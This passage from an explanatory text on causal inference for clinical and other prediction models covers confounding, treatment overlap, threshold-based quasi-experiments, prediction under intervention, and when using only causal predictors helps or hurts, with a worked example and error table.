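
The drug halves the risk of death in both severe and non-severe patients, yet treated patients die more often. Severity is a confounder, because severe patients are more likely both to be treated and to die. Half of the 1,000 patients are severe, so 11% would die if everyone were treated and 22% if no one were.

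This adjustment requires records of every important confounder, and collecting more of the same data cannot confirm that none is missing. It also requires overlap in treatment, meaning that some patients of each kind get the drug and some do not. In the intensive-care example, the records would include no untreated patients. Comparing the inputs of past and future patients does not reveal this gap, because only the treatment has changed.

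A risk threshold can create a quasi-experiment. Patients with predicted risks of 6.9% and 7.1% are nearly alike, but they receive different care under a 7% threshold, so comparing their outcomes estimates the treatment's effect. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) extends this method to models and thresholds that change as new patients arrive. The estimate applies only near the threshold, so it would not reveal the danger to patients with a predicted risk of 5%.

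A model can also predict outcomes under a specified treatment strategy. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) predicts a patient's ten-year risk if they take no statins or blood-pressure drugs throughout, or if they continue their current treatment. It splits each past patient's follow-up into intervals at every change of treatment and adjusts the risk in each interval to what it would have been under the specified strategy. A doctor can combine the untreated risk with a drug's effect in trials to estimate the risk with treatment. If the untreated risk is 20% and the drug cuts risk by a quarter, the risk with treatment is 15%.

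Finally, a modeller can look for a relation that stays the same across environments, such as hospitals or periods, in the hope that it will also hold in a new one. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) tested this on survival records of hospital patients, with the number of other illnesses defining the environments. The relation between survival and the full set of predictors was not stable, and the method identified only age and cancer as plausible causes. But stability across past environments does not guarantee that a relation will hold under a policy that none of them tried. If every hospital gives intensive care for a condition, the death rate could be a stable 5% across all of them and still rise if that care were withdrawn.

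### Causal and non-causal predictors

A common recommendation is to use only inputs that cause the outcome, because other correlations may break when conditions change. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, show that this can either help or hurt if some causes are unrecorded. In their main example the outcome Y has a recorded cause C and a hidden cause H. A third variable X does not affect Y, but it carries information about H:

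Y = H + C + noise, X = H − C + noise.

H, C and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from C alone is C. The best prediction from C and X together is C + (X + C)/2, because X + C equals H plus noise. The table gives the expected squared errors of both models, which were fitted before the shift.

| Shift | C only | C and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 |
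| Average of H rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Noise with standard deviation 2 added to H | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Noise with standard deviation 2 added to X | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Noise with standard deviation 4 added to X | 2.0 | 5.5 |

Dropping X helps only if its link to H becomes much weaker. If H itself changes, a model that uses only the recorded cause, C, does far worse than one that also uses X. Adding noise to H produces exactly the same distribution of C and X as adding the same amount of noise to X, so a modeller who has only unlabelled inputs from the target setting cannot tell whether to keep X.

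When different shifts leave different traces in the inputs, a modeller can learn from past environments when to drop a variable. Zuo and Wang tested such a method on two years of hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., treating each day as an environment and predicting from four weather variables. The method's mean squared error was 33.8, compared with 35.1 for a model that always used all four variables. A method that keeps only relations that are stable across days found none, so it predicted a constant and had an error of 47.4. A model that adjusted every coefficient to the day's weather did best, with an error of 30.4.

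Adjusting every coefficient is riskier when the target is unusual. On census data from US states and Puerto Rico, one version of that model had an error of 24.1 for Alaska, against 0.78 for ordinary regression, because Alaska was far outside the range of the training states. Neither test involved a new policy, so the results show accuracy under natural shifts, not the effects of acting on a prediction.

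Using only causal predictors would not have solved the pneumonia problem either, because asthma did affect survival in those hospitals, partly by getting patients into intensive care. The model went wrong because the proposed policy would have removed that care.

### When prediction is enough

Many uses of a model do not require any of this, because the decision does not affect the predicted outcome. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs the probability of rain, which carrying it will not change. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) makes the same point about pneumonia. The unedited model, in which asthma lowers risk, is correct for an insurer that wants to know how many patients will die under the care they receive. A version edited to show asthmatics' risk at home would overestimate their deaths.

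This defence depends on how people use the prediction. If the insurer stopped paying for intensive care for patients with a low predicted risk, it would face the same problem as the hospital. Sometimes publishing a forecast is enough to change the outcome. *Outside the Echo Chamber* gives the example of election forecasts, which affect the result by changing campaign spending and turnout.
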